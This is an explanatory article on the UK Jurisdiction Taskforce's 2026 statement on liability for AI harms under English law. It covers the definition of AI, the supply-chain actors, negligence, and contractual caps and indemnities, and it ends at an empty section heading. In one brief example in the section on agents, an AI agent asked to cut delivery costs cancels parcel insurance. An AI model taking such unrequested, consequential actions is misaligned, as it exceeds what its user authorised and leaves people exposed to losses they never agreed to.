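# The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on liability for AI harms

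## The Taskforce, the consultation and the law it starts from

The Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms explains when the private law of England and Wales makes someone pay for loss that results from the use of artificial intelligence. It comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of judges, lawyers and technology specialists that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. The UKJT published a consultation text (the draft) in mid-January 2026 and replaced it with the finished text (the final statement) on 7 July 2026. Both define AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that nobody determined or programmed its outputs in advance.

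Henderson Chambers' *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) gives 15 January as the date the consultation opened, while Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* gives 14 January. The UKJT held an online event on 27 January and took written responses until 13 February. The draft ran to about 90 pages, according to Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (2026), a write-up by someone who attended the event. By July the text had grown to 130 pages, according to the Law Gazette.

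The UKJT put three questions to consultees, which Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement* reproduces in full. The first was whether the subjects were appropriate and useful, whether the drafters had dealt with them usefully and, if not, what else within the project's scope needed attention. The second was whether the approach to defining AI was appropriate, and the third was whether consultees had any other comments on the approach or the conclusions. The UKJT did not ask what the law ought to be, but some consultees commented on that too. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), which answered on behalf of injured claimants, asked in its response, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), for a fuller treatment of causation and defective products. It also asked for specially trained judges and wider strict liability for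 self-driving vehicles. It did not answer the question about defining AI, which it said was outside its expertise.

### Who wrote it, and why

Sir Geoffrey Vos chaired the UKJT throughout the project as Master of the Rolls, the judge who heads civil justice in England and Wales. Vos (2025), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls to the LawTech UK Conference*, dated the group's founding to 2018, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's own website gives 2020. The ten people listed on the website include three judges (Vos, Lord Justice Snowden and Sir Antony Zacaroli), two senior barristers, a Law Commissioner, people from Linklaters, DocuSign and the City of London Corporation, and an observer from the Financial Conduct Authority. The UKJT sits under LawtechUK, a programme funded by a Ministry of Justice grant that exists partly to promote English law as a choice for technology business. That aim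 gives the UKJT a reason to present English law as ready for AI, which is the conclusion it reaches.

Six barristers, rather than the Taskforce's members, drafted the text: Matthew Lavy KC, who led the work, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner. They consulted eight other experts, three of whom (Lawrence Akka KC, David Quest KC and Professor Sarah Green) also sit on the UKJT. Another of the eight, Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon, has since published one of the fuller summaries. Much of the other commentary comes from the drafters' chambers or from commercial law firms. APIL's response is useful for balance because its members act for injured people.

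The UKJT set up a subcommittee on liability for AI harms in December 2024 (Whittaker, 2026, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*). Vos announced the project publicly in his Mansion House speech on 12 March 2025 and gave three reasons for it. First, lawmakers and lawyers elsewhere had already started work on the subject. The European Commission had proposed a directive under which a court would, in certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's breach and the AI output that did the damage, unless the defendant disproved it. An American project to draw up principles of AI liability had begun in October 2024. Second, people in the UK were calling for regulation and new liabilities, and the Government needed a reliable account of the existing law to judge those calls against. The third reason, which he thought perhaps the strongest, was "genuine market uncertainty" about when developers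 and users of AI might be liable.

The first reason has weakened since. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* reports that the European Commission had withdrawn its proposal by the time of the consultation. The EU's AI Act, which was enacted, does not deal with private liability. Vos had said that the work would consider whether legislation was necessary, but when the final statement came out, Lavy told the Law Gazette that the drafters had "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be". The UKJT explains only how courts are likely to apply existing law and leaves proposing reform to the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law.

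### What a non-binding statement can do

No court has to follow a UKJT statement. The main reason to take one seriously is what happened to the first, which the UKJT published in November 2019 on cryptoassets and smart contracts (contracts that run at least partly as computer code).

Within weeks the High Court had to decide whether bitcoin is property. A hacker had locked a company's computer systems and demanded a ransom. The company's insurer paid 109.25 bitcoins, worth US$950,000, and traced 96 of them to an address at the Bitfinex exchange. The insurer asked for a proprietary injunction, an order that stops others from disposing of assets the claimant says it owns. The court could grant one only if bitcoins were property. English lawyers had traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property, physical things and rights that their holder can enforce by suing, such as debts. A bitcoin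 is neither, but the UKJT had argued that it could still be property. According to the official summary, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), Mr Justice Bryan adopted the UKJT's reasoning on the point and granted the injunction. In a passage that SCL's *AA v Persons Unknown* quotes, he called the analysis "compelling".

So a judge can quickly turn a UKJT statement into law. But the precedent is a little weaker than its fame suggests. The insurer applied without notice to the other side, so nobody was in court to argue that the UKJT was wrong. Bryan J also had other support, including an older House of Lords test for what counts as property and a decision from Singapore. His conclusion has lasted. The Law Commission reported on digital assets in 2023, and when Vos spoke in March 2025, a two-clause bill to put the matter into statute was going through the House of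 Lords.

The UKJT followed the 2019 statement with one on digital securities in February 2023 and one on insolvency and digital assets in April 2024, which makes the statement on AI the fourth. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that courts will consider the AI statement and find it persuasive. That seems likely, but its reasoning will be harder to adopt in full than that of the 2019 statement. The question of whether bitcoin is property has a yes or no answer, so a judge who agrees with the reasoning can adopt all of it. Liability for AI harms depends more on the facts. If a patient is injured, for example, whether a software company should pay depends on what the company knew, what it tested and what the hospital did with the product. A judge will probably use parts of the AI statement's reasoning and then have to apply the law to those facts.

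### Contract, tort and negligence

The final statement is written for readers who know some English law. The minimum needed to understand it is explained below, with one example that doesn't involve AI.

A scaffolder puts up a scaffold on the front of a shop. A plank falls and breaks a passer-by's shoulder.

Whittaker describes two broad sources of liability: responsibilities that people take on voluntarily, mainly by contract, and liability that the law imposes on them, mainly through tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can claim damages. The shop owner hired the scaffolder under a contract. If the scaffolder promised to finish by Monday and finished on Wednesday, he has broken the contract, and it may not matter how careful he was. The passer-by has no contract with either of them, so her claim has to be in tort. The relevant tort is negligence,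 which means causing foreseeable harm by failing to take reasonable care where a duty of care exists.

The UKJT expects contracts to settle most disputes between businesses that supply and use AI. It still focuses mostly on negligence, because that is where the law is uncertain and because many people whom AI might hurt are in the passer-by's position.

To win in negligence she must establish four things, which A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists in the order a court would normally take them.

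The scaffolder must have owed her a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or group. Someone who stacks heavy boards above a pavement plainly owes this duty to the people walking underneath. He must also have breached the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonable person in his position would have done. A competent scaffolder fastens the planks and checks them. If he did both and a plank fell anyway because of a flaw that no reasonable inspection would have found, he was not negligent, and the passer-by generally bears the loss herself. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the general position in English law is that the loss from non-deliberate harm stays with the person who suffers it unless someone was negligent. The main exceptions are contractual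 promises and certain defective products.

His breach must also have caused the injury. Under the usual "but-for" test, it did so only if she would not have been injured without it. If he left the planks loose, but the wind that day was strong enough to tear off even correctly fastened planks, his carelessness made no difference and her claim fails. The loss must also have been sufficiently foreseeable. A broken shoulder is a foreseeable result of a falling plank. But if the plank had instead split a sealed crate in a passing van and released a gas that nobody had reason to suspect was there, someone who fell ill three streets away might well lose because their illness was not foreseeable enough.

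She has to prove all this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each disputed fact must be more likely than not. Suppose the scaffolder argues that a lorry clipped one of the poles and shook the plank free. If the judge thinks it 60% likely that the loose fastening was to blame, the law treats that as established and the passer-by recovers in full, but at 45% she recovers nothing. The rule matters a great deal for AI, where the claimant may have no way of finding out why a system produced its output, and so no way of showing that her explanation is more likely than not.

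#### Injury and money

So far the harm has been physical, meaning personal injury or damage to property. English law restricts claims for pure economic loss much more tightly. This is financial loss that does not result from injury or damage to the claimant's property. Suppose the plank smashes the window of the café next door to the shop, and the owner has to close for the day. She can normally claim for the glass and for the £900 she would have taken. If the plank lands in the street instead, and she loses the same £900 because the police close the pavement, she normally can't claim anything, even though the scaffolder was just as careless.

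A claimant with only economic loss can sometimes still claim. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that the claimant needs a special relationship with the defendant, in which the defendant has assumed responsibility. A defendant assumes responsibility by taking on a task or giving advice in a way that, judged objectively, creates a duty to the person relying on it. For example, the café owner might ask the scaffolder when the pavement will be clear, explain that she is about to buy £2,000 of food for a street stall on Saturday, and get a considered answer that Saturday will be fine. If he gave that answer carelessly and she loses the food, she may have a claim, even though they had no contract and no plank fell. Much of what AI systems produce is advice, predictions and text, so much of the harm they do will be purely financial.

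#### New facts and old cases

Judges, rather than Parliament, made most of these rules case by case, and "common law" here means law made in this way. A court follows earlier decisions, and those of higher courts bind it. When no earlier decision covers the facts, the judge looks for the most similar decisions and asks whether the same reasoning holds. If the scaffolder had used boards made of a new plastic, the judge would find no precedent on plastic boards but plenty on things that fall from buildings, and could use those without much trouble.

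The UKJT thinks most harm from AI is like the plastic boards. SCL reports that the UKJT distinguishes true novelty, which it thinks is rare, from cases where the facts are new but settled principles apply fairly straightforwardly. The UKJT concedes that courts have never before had to deal with autonomy in anything but human beings. There is also hardly any case law to check its position against. In a passage quoted by the Law Gazette, the drafters accept that negligence "does not appear to have been so applied to date" to failures of AI. Almost everything in the final statement about negligence and AI is therefore a forecast of what judges will do, though the drafters are well placed to make it.

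### Scope

The legal statement deals with non-deliberate harm under the private law of England and Wales, which governs claims between people and companies. It does not cover criminal law, or the law of Scotland and Northern Ireland, which have their own legal systems. It concentrates on non-deliberate harm because, as Henderson Chambers put it in January, English law generally already provides redress against deliberate wrongdoers, and it rarely matters that they used AI as the tool. However, the final statement also covers deceit, a tort that requires someone to have known that what they said was false or to have been reckless about whether it was.

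Whittaker lists what the drafters left out: the economic torts (wrongs such as conspiring to damage a business), competition claims, intellectual property, data protection, the use of AI by public authorities, and how contracts are formed when AI is involved. The larger omissions include disputes over copyright in training data and questions specific to councils or government departments that use AI to make decisions about people. APIL accepted that data protection was out of scope but pointed out that several of the draft's scenarios, including chatbots making statements and professionals using AI, will routinely involve personal data. A claimant in one of those cases may also have a data protection claim, which the final statement does not discuss.

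The main conclusions changed little between January and July, according to Mishcon de Reya and *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026). The drafters added passages on non-delegable duties (which leave their holder liable even when someone else was engaged to perform them), on "material contribution" as an alternative to the but-for test, and on reducing damages where the victim was partly at fault. They also rewrote the test for who counts as the publisher of an AI-generated defamatory statement.

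## What the statement means by AI, and who is in the supply chain

The UKJT kept its definition of AI as "a technology that is autonomous" after the consultation. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose UK chapter adopts the UKJT's definition, explains "technology" as a non-natural system that came about through systematic processes. The drafters deliberately did not require the system to be man-made or a machine, so an AI designed by another AI would presumably count.

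The other word, "autonomous", refers to outputs that nobody fixed in advance. The legal statement describes three features of autonomy. First, even someone who knows the exact input can't reliably predict the output. Second, the reasoning is opaque, so people can't see how the system got from the input to the output. Third, the user has only limited control over the output.

### Why autonomy rather than machine learning

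AI has no universally agreed definition and takes many forms. According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, the drafters settled on autonomy because they thought it was the most salient of AI's new characteristics and the one most closely connected with legal uncertainty.

The statement could have defined AI by a technique instead, such as machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, but that definition would have included some ordinary things. For example, a bank might run machine learning on its old loan records and get three yes-or-no questions that a clerk could apply by hand and a court could easily understand. The definition would also go out of date if engineers started building AI in some other way.

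The UKJT also considered adaptability, a system's capacity to change how it behaves. The Government's 2023 White Paper on AI regulation had relied on both adaptivity and autonomy. Bristows report that the UKJT left adaptability out because any legal issue it raised would already arise from autonomy. This reasoning is mostly right, but products that change after sale also raise timing questions that have little to do with predictability. APIL, for example, asked whether the time limit for a product claim runs from the original sale or from a later software update.

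### Testing the definition

A chatbot that works from a script is clearly not AI under the definition, even if the company advertises it as AI. For example, a train company's website might offer five buttons, each leading to a paragraph that someone in customer services wrote. If the paragraph on refunds is wrong, a person made the mistake. The distinction has some legal effect. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the UKJT thinks a court is more likely to treat a chatbot's statements as made on a company's behalf if the outputs are predetermined.

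A random-number generator is harder to classify. Suppose a tax office chooses which returns to audit using a device that turns electrical noise into numbers. Nobody determined the numbers in advance, so on a literal reading the device is AI. The tax office also can't predict or control the next number. But the device isn't opaque, since a page of documentation explains the whole process. Robolawyer treats the three marks as requirements, which would exclude the generator because it isn't opaque. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describe them as an elaboration of what "autonomous" means, which leaves the question open. The answer matters little in practice. A judge wouldn't need to decide whether such a device was AI to find that a hospital was careless to let it set drug doses.

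A trading program with 40,000 hand-written rules and no random element would fall outside the definition because programmers wrote every rule. It would always produce the same orders from the same market data, and Chambers expressly contrast AI with deterministic software. Yet a trader who relies on the program may find it as hard to predict as any AI, have no idea why it sold at 2.14 pm, and have no control beyond an off switch, so all three marks are present for the trader. The difference is that an engineer with enough time could trace the sale back to rules that somebody wrote.

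That difference mattered in a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a customer's trading program sold at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that they were void for mistake, an argument that depended on what the customer had known. Because the program was deterministic, the Court of Appeal looked at the knowledge of the programmer who wrote it, and the exchange lost. If a language model had placed the orders, no programmer would have written the pricing rule, and the court would have had much less evidence of what the customer knew.

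A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is the central case of AI under the definition. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting how a text continues, and its answers result from those numbers. The software normally adds some randomness to the choice of each word, so the same question can get different replies. An engineer can turn most of that randomness off, and the model will then give much the same reply every time. It is still AI, because nobody chose that reply or wrote rules that produce it. Robolawyer's gloss on "autonomous" as "non-deterministic" is therefore slightly inaccurate, because on an engineer's reading of that word, changing one setting could take a language model outside the definition.

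An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that works out its own steps towards a goal the user sets. For example, if a warehouse manager tells an agent to cut delivery costs, it might switch to a cheaper carrier but also save money by cancelling the insurance on the parcels. An agent shows all three marks more strongly than a chatbot does, because the user sees less of what happens between the instruction and the result.

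The definition doesn't distinguish between an agent and a simple chatbot, but the degree of autonomy may affect who is liable. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that, under the final statement, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when operating autonomously. But A&O Shearman reports that the UKJT concedes that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing the law of tort.

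### Whether the label matters

For most purposes it doesn't matter whether a system counts as AI, because the definition only sets the scope of the statement and no liability in English private law depends on it. A court would apply the same law of negligence to the trading program and the language model.

The individual marks matter more, because they complicate different parts of a claim. If an output was unpredictable, the defendant may say that the harm was not foreseeable. Opacity makes it harder to prove what went wrong, and limited control raises the question of whether the user is the right person to sue. A system can have one mark without another. A neural network that reads handwritten postcodes, for example, may be completely opaque but so reliable that people can predict its output. Control also varies along the supply chain. A hospital can't change how its scan-reading software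 works, but the developer can retrain it.

The EU's AI Act needs a more precise definition of AI than the UKJT's, because companies whose systems meet it can face legal duties and fines. A&O Shearman's *Legal liability of AI dealing with minds immeasurably superior to ours* quotes the wording under discussion in June 2023, which covered machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act as passed in 2024 adds that the system must infer from its input how to generate those outputs. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules people wrote, so the trading program is outside both the EU's definition and the UKJT's. The random-number generator infers nothing, so it is more clearly outside the EU's definition than the UKJT's.

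The two texts also use "autonomy" differently. In the AI Act it means some degree of independence from human involvement, which is close to the everyday meaning. A lift that runs without an operator has a little autonomy in the AI Act's sense but none in the UKJT's, because engineers programmed everything it does.

The UKJT's unusual use of "autonomous" drew a little criticism during the consultation. Robolawyer said the definition didn't "sit right" at first, because the dictionary meaning of autonomy is self-government, but seemed satisfied by the drafters' explanation. After publication, A&O Shearman called the definition "deceptively simple and all-encompassing". The dictionary point has some force, because "autonomous" may suggest to a non-lawyer that the system itself is responsible for what it does, whereas the UKJT starts from the premise that AI is not a legal person and can't be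 liable for anything.

### Perceived and actual uncertainty

The drafters focus on autonomy because of the legal uncertainty it creates, which CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes is both perceived and actual. The uncertainty is only perceived when people think AI makes the law unclear but a lawyer could give a fairly confident answer. For example, a radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether she reads a scan with AI or with the naked eye. There is actual uncertainty when existing law doesn't supply the answer. No English court has decided whether an AI tool can make a statement on a company's behalf for the purposes of a negligence claim, so a lawyer advising on that question has to predict how a court would decide it.

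In its summary of the draft, Mishcon de Reya explains that even perceived uncertainty could hold back the adoption of AI and lead businesses to spend money on precautions they may not need, such as insurance. The UKJT therefore wanted to address it before the courts did. However, the Law Gazette reports that Vos again spoke of "genuine uncertainty" at the July launch, so he did not see the problem as only one of perception.

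The UKJT slightly overstates how new the problem is when it says that courts have only ever dealt with autonomy in humans. A horse is unpredictable, nobody can inspect its reasoning, and its rider has limited control, so it falls outside the definition of AI only because it isn't a technology. English judges dealt with harm by animals for centuries, and the Animals Act 1971 now covers much of it. That history supports the UKJT's view that the law can cope with AI. However, the law imposed liability without fault for dangerous animals, and the UKJT thinks such liability is available for AI only in narrow circumstances.

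The distinction between perceived and actual uncertainty also leaves out uncertainty about who will win, which matters to anyone thinking of suing. A lawyer can be sure which rule applies and still have little idea of the outcome. The UKJT repeatedly describes liability as highly fact-sensitive, and facts about AI can be expensive to establish. APIL warned that doubts about proving causation would make these cases very risky for law firms to take on, so injured people would struggle to find a lawyer. Even where the final statement makes clear that negligence applies, an injured person may be unable to bring a claim.

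### The six actors

Some of the uncertainty comes from the number of businesses involved rather than from the technology. Whittaker reports that the final statement describes them using a list of six actors from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. The table lists all six, using a hypothetical tool that looks for tumours on chest scans as an example.

| Actor | What it does | In the scan-reading example |
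|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Supplies data for training or running the system | Five hospitals that license 300,000 old chest scans, with their radiologists' findings |
| Foundation model developer | Builds a general-purpose model on which others build products | A large company whose model can describe almost any image |
| Application developer | Builds a product for a particular use, often on someone else's model | A medical software firm that trains the model further on the old scans, so that it marks suspected tumours |
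| Hosting supplier | Runs the system on its computers | A cloud company that processes each new scan and sends back the result |
| User | Puts the system to use | An NHS trust that buys the tool, and the radiologist who works with it |
| Affected third party | May suffer harm without having used the system | The patient |

One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops foundation models and also offers ChatGPT, an application, to the public. The draft defined application developers to include those who design, deploy, operate and maintain an application. An NHS trust that adapted a foundation model for its own radiologists could therefore be both an application developer and a user.

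Robolawyer asked about the word "user" at the consultation event and learned that it covers organisations as well as individuals. Lawyers often call a business or professional that uses AI a deployer, which distinguishes an NHS trust from a teenager asking a chatbot about homework. The list isn't exhaustive, and Chambers add compute providers, which supply the processing power, and brokers.

Suppose the tool marks nothing on a scan that shows a 9 mm tumour. The radiologist reports the scan as clear, and another doctor finds the cancer eight months later. Any of the first five actors might have contributed. The old scans may have included very few tumours that small, or the foundation model may shrink images before processing them and lose fine detail. The software firm may have made the tool less sensitive because radiologists complained about false alarms. The cloud company may have been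 running last year's version. The trust may have used the tool with a type of scanner that the instructions ruled out, and the radiologist may have spent twenty seconds on the scan because the tool had marked nothing.

There is some evidence that problems travel along the chain like this. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, showed that a base model provider's design choices affect the products others make by training the model further, and that explanations pass imperfectly from one actor to the next, which can cause consequential misunderstandings. In the example, the software firm may not know that the foundation model shrinks images, and the radiologist almost certainly doesn't.

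Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly points out that nobody in the supply chain can see all of it. A provider may know little about how its customers will deploy a system, and a deployer may know little about how people will use it. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) contrasts AI with many conventional technology arrangements, which involve fewer participants. Some conventional systems also have many suppliers, and a hospital's booking system may depend on a dozen. But when a booking system fails, an engineer can usually find the faulty line of code and the company that wrote it, whereas there may be no such line behind the missed tumour.

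Most of these actors have contracts with their neighbours in the chain. For instance, the trust has a contract with the software firm, which has contracts with the foundation model developer and the cloud company. The patient, who is being treated on the NHS, has no contract with any of them, including the trust.

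## How contracts divide the risk

The legal statement says that contract "will generally be the primary basis on which liability for harm is allocated" among businesses in an AI supply chain (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). It also says that contracts about AI pose "no special difficulty". Clyde & Co explain that the ordinary rules on interpreting a contract, proving a breach and working out damages apply. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* concludes that businesses in the chain should treat negligence claims against each other as a fallback.

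The final statement doesn't go much further than this on contract, because the result depends on what the businesses agreed. Clyde & Co give the example of a retailer whose AI system badly underestimates demand for a best-selling product before Christmas. Suppose the product is a toy robot, and the retailer loses £5m in profit because it ordered too few. It bought the system from an application developer, which built it on a foundation model from a much larger company, the model supplier. The retailer has a contract with the application developer but none with the model supplier.

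### Warranties, indemnities and caps

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true or will be true. Here the application developer might promise that, for at least 95% of product lines, the forecast will be within 10% of actual sales. If the retailer sells 1,000 lines and the tool misses that range for more than 50 of them, the developer has broken the contract, however carefully it built and tested the tool. The retailer can show this by comparing the forecasts with its sales records. To prove negligence, it would have to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently, which is difficult when nobody can see how the tool reached its forecasts.

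An accuracy threshold may still not protect the customer. If the tool gets only 40 lines wrong but one of them is the toy robot, the developer has kept its promise and the retailer bears the whole £5m loss.

Causation can also be hard to prove. If the tool gets 90 lines wrong, the developer might argue that it would still have got 50 wrong had it just met the threshold. If those 50 were a matter of luck, there is a 56% chance (50 out of 90) that the toy robot would have been among them, so the retailer can't show that the breach probably caused its loss. A judge might well reject this arithmetic, for instance if all the extra errors came from one fault that affected popular toys. But it fits a point in Mishcon de Reya's summary of the draft, that when a contract governs the dispute, the new issues AI raises are mostly about causation. The retailer could have avoided the problem by asking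 for a separate promise about its hundred best-selling lines.

If the contract contains no such promise, the law may imply one. Taylor Wessing (2025) list implied terms that a system is fit for purpose, of satisfactory quality and as described, but note that it is debatable whether AI counts as a product for these purposes. If the tool is a service, the usual implied term between businesses is only that the supplier will use reasonable care and skill, so the retailer would have to prove carelessness.

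An indemnity is a promise to cover a particular loss if it happens, often the cost of a claim by someone else. For example, if the retailer also uses the model to write product descriptions, it might want an indemnity in case a publisher sues it for copying. Shoosmiths report that indemnities for intellectual property claims are becoming more common, but that AI vendors are reluctant to cover what customers do with their systems. This is understandable, since a vendor can't investigate thousands of customers' businesses the way it can investigate its own training data.

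A customer can also indemnify the supplier. Clyde & Co describe a milder arrangement, in which a foundation model developer excludes liability for the customer's particular use of the model and makes the customer responsible for testing and oversight.

An exclusion removes liability for a particular kind of loss, while a cap limits the amount. English courts have usually read an exclusion of "indirect or consequential loss" narrowly, so it might not stop the retailer from claiming ordinary lost profits. An exclusion of "loss of profit" would probably bar the whole claim, because the retailer lost nothing else. Suppliers commonly cap liability at a fixed sum or at the fees the customer paid over the previous year, which for software may be tiny compared with the damage it can do.

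### The statutory limits

Parliament has restricted these terms in two main statutes. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 covers contracts between businesses, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 covers contracts between a business and a consumer.

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't exclude or limit its liability for death or personal injury that its negligence causes. It can exclude or limit liability for other loss from negligence only if the term is reasonable. The same test applies to liability for breach of contract where the customer dealt on the supplier's written standard terms, so a cap that the two sides properly negotiated may not have to meet it.

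The supplier has to prove that the term was reasonable. The judge considers the parties' relative bargaining power and what they knew or should have known when they made the contract, rather than how large the loss turned out to be. If the term caps liability at a fixed sum, the judge also considers, under the Act, the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured itself.

In *St Albans v ICL*, a computer company supplied a council with a program for administering the poll tax. An error overstated the local population by nearly 3,000, so the council set the tax too low, and the trial judge put its loss at about £1.3m. The contract capped the company's liability at £100,000. The judge held that the cap was unreasonable, partly because the company had £50m of insurance, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 1996.

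Five years later, in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson*, a mail-order business claimed about £5.5m over a failed software system. The supplier had limited its liability to the price, roughly £104,600. This time the Court of Appeal upheld the limit, because experienced businesses of similar strength had negotiated the deal and could judge for themselves whether it was fair.

Taylor Wessing think suppliers take a significant risk by relying on exclusions and limits against other businesses, whereas Pinsent Masons stress that courts are reluctant to disturb commercial terms. Both are right about some contracts, since a start-up that clicked "accept" on a huge company's terms is more like the council, while a bank that spent six months negotiating is more like the mail-order business.

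But the 1977 Act may not apply. Its main controls don't operate where the parties chose English law and the law of a country outside the UK would otherwise have applied. Many foundation model developers are based abroad. An application developer that contracts directly with an American company could therefore be unable to use the reasonableness test, even if English law governs the contract. If Californian law governs it, the application developer would usually have to rely on the protection California offers. The application developer needs to check which company it contracted with, and under which law, before assuming that a judge would strike down a low cap.

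#### Consumers

Consumers have stronger protection than businesses. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, fit for any purpose the consumer made known, and as described, and the trader can't contract out of these duties. If the trader supplies a service, it must use reasonable care and skill. Terms that create a significant imbalance against the consumer, contrary to good faith, don't bind the consumer. As with business contracts, no term can exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury.

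Laytons' *Artificial intelligence (AI) and legal liability* argues that contract rules older than AI don't give consumers enough mandatory protection. This seems a little harsh, since the Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a whole chapter on digital content, but the Act does leave gaps. Its quality rules generally don't cover a free chatbot, because the consumer hasn't paid for it. If someone pays £20 a month for a chatbot that gives her one wrong answer about her pension, the chatbot may still be of satisfactory quality, because a reasonable person would expect some mistakes. She would have a better case if the company had advertised it as a reliable pensions adviser.

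### The squeezed middle

In the retailer example, suppose a fault in the foundation model caused the bad forecast and put both the application developer and the model supplier in breach of their contracts. The developer's liability to the retailer is capped at £5m, and the supplier's liability to the developer is capped at £100,000.

The retailer recovers its full £5m loss from the application developer. The developer recovers £100,000 from the model supplier and bears the remaining £4.9m itself. The model supplier pays only 2% of the loss, although it made the mistake. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the loss and the caps, assuming that everyone can pay.

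| Loss and caps | Retailer bears | Application developer bears | Model supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5m loss, caps of £5m and £100,000 | £0 | £4.9m | £100,000 |
| £8m loss, same caps | £3m | £4.9m | £100,000 |
| £5m loss, application developer's cap cut to £1m | £4m | £900,000 | £100,000 |
| £5m loss, model supplier's cap raised to £5m | £0 | £0 | £5m |

A&O Shearman call this position the "squeezed middle". They use "delta risk" for the difference between what the application developer owes its customers and what it can recover from its own suppliers. The developer can reduce this risk by lowering its own liability cap, but then the retailer bears more of the loss and may buy from someone else. It can also ask the model supplier for a higher cap, but a small customer has little bargaining power.

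The promises may differ as well as the caps. If the application developer guaranteed 95% accuracy but the model supplier promised only to keep the model running, the supplier hasn't broken its contract and doesn't owe even the £100,000. CMS advise businesses to align their warranties, indemnities, exclusions and caps along the whole chain. This is sensible, but an application developer can do it only if its supplier and customer agree.

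The gap between what the application developer owes and what it can recover grows when many customers depend on the same AI model. Clyde & Co point out that one defect in a widely used model may affect thousands of users at once. Suppose the application developer supplies twenty retailers, and each loses £5m that Christmas. The developer owes them £100m. If the model supplier's cap covers all claims in a year, as many caps do, the developer still recovers only £100,000.

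Few small software companies could pay £100m. If this one has £2m in assets and no insurance, the retailers will share £2.1m, or £105,000 each before the costs of the insolvency. They will bear about 98% of the loss, even though they negotiated full protection. A generous cap is therefore worth much less than it appears if the company offering it cannot pay. Browne Jacobson warn public bodies that AI developers are often start-ups that may lack the assets or insurance to meet a claim.

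### How businesses negotiate these terms

The UKJT is right that the law lets businesses divide the risk as they choose, within statutory limits. Whittaker notes that how negotiations work in practice is a different issue, and he refers readers to *Risky Business*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, on that issue.

In 2024, the government warned that businesses using AI may be "on the hook" for risks they can't fully understand or mitigate, because those risks arise further up the supply chain. The warning came in early findings from a review of liability, reported by Pinsent Masons. It weakens the usual argument for letting commercial parties set their own terms, which is that they know their business and can price the risks. The retailer knows the toy business, but it and the application developer may not know what could go wrong inside the foundation model.

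Many customers don't negotiate. *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*, a pilot study of generative AI providers' terms and conditions, found that providers tended to present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social media platforms, even though their systems generate the content. The study compared published terms, so it is better evidence of what providers first offer than of what a large customer can obtain. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to those who deploy their systems.

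Large customers can negotiate for more protection. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’* advises banks, insurers and investment firms to consider whether a supplier's use of AI justifies "enhanced" liability terms. A bank may well get such terms from a software company that needs its business. But if the software company can't get equivalent terms from its model supplier, it will bear even more of the risk itself.

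The trade body techUK is warier than the UKJT of relying on contract. In a May 2026 article on Wired-Gov, it said organisations were falling back on contract and tort to manage risks that these were "never designed to address". That goes too far for contract, which businesses have used for centuries to allocate risks they didn't fully understand, such as storms at sea. But marine insurers had long records of lost ships, whereas a company pricing the risk that a model released last month will fail has very little data.

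### People who signed nothing

Contracts offer much less protection to people outside the chain. Generally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly provides for it, or if the term is meant to benefit them and the parties didn't intend otherwise. However, commercial contracts routinely exclude the Act.

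The software firm may have warranted to the NHS trust that its scan-reading tool would find 97% of tumours, but the patient whose tumour it missed normally can't sue on that promise. The firm normally can't use a £1m cap in the contract to reduce what it owes her either, because she never agreed to it. If she wins a negligence claim instead, the contract may still determine whether the firm or the trust ultimately pays, for example through an indemnity, alongside the statutory rules on contribution between people liable for the same damage.

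People who lose only money usually find it harder to recover compensation. The factory that makes the toy robots would have sold another 200,000 if the forecast had been right. It has a contract with the retailer, but the retailer never promised to order that many. It has no contract with the application developer or the model supplier, and its loss is purely economic, so it will probably recover nothing unless one of them assumed responsibility to it.

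## Why no one is vicariously liable for an AI, and what fills the gap

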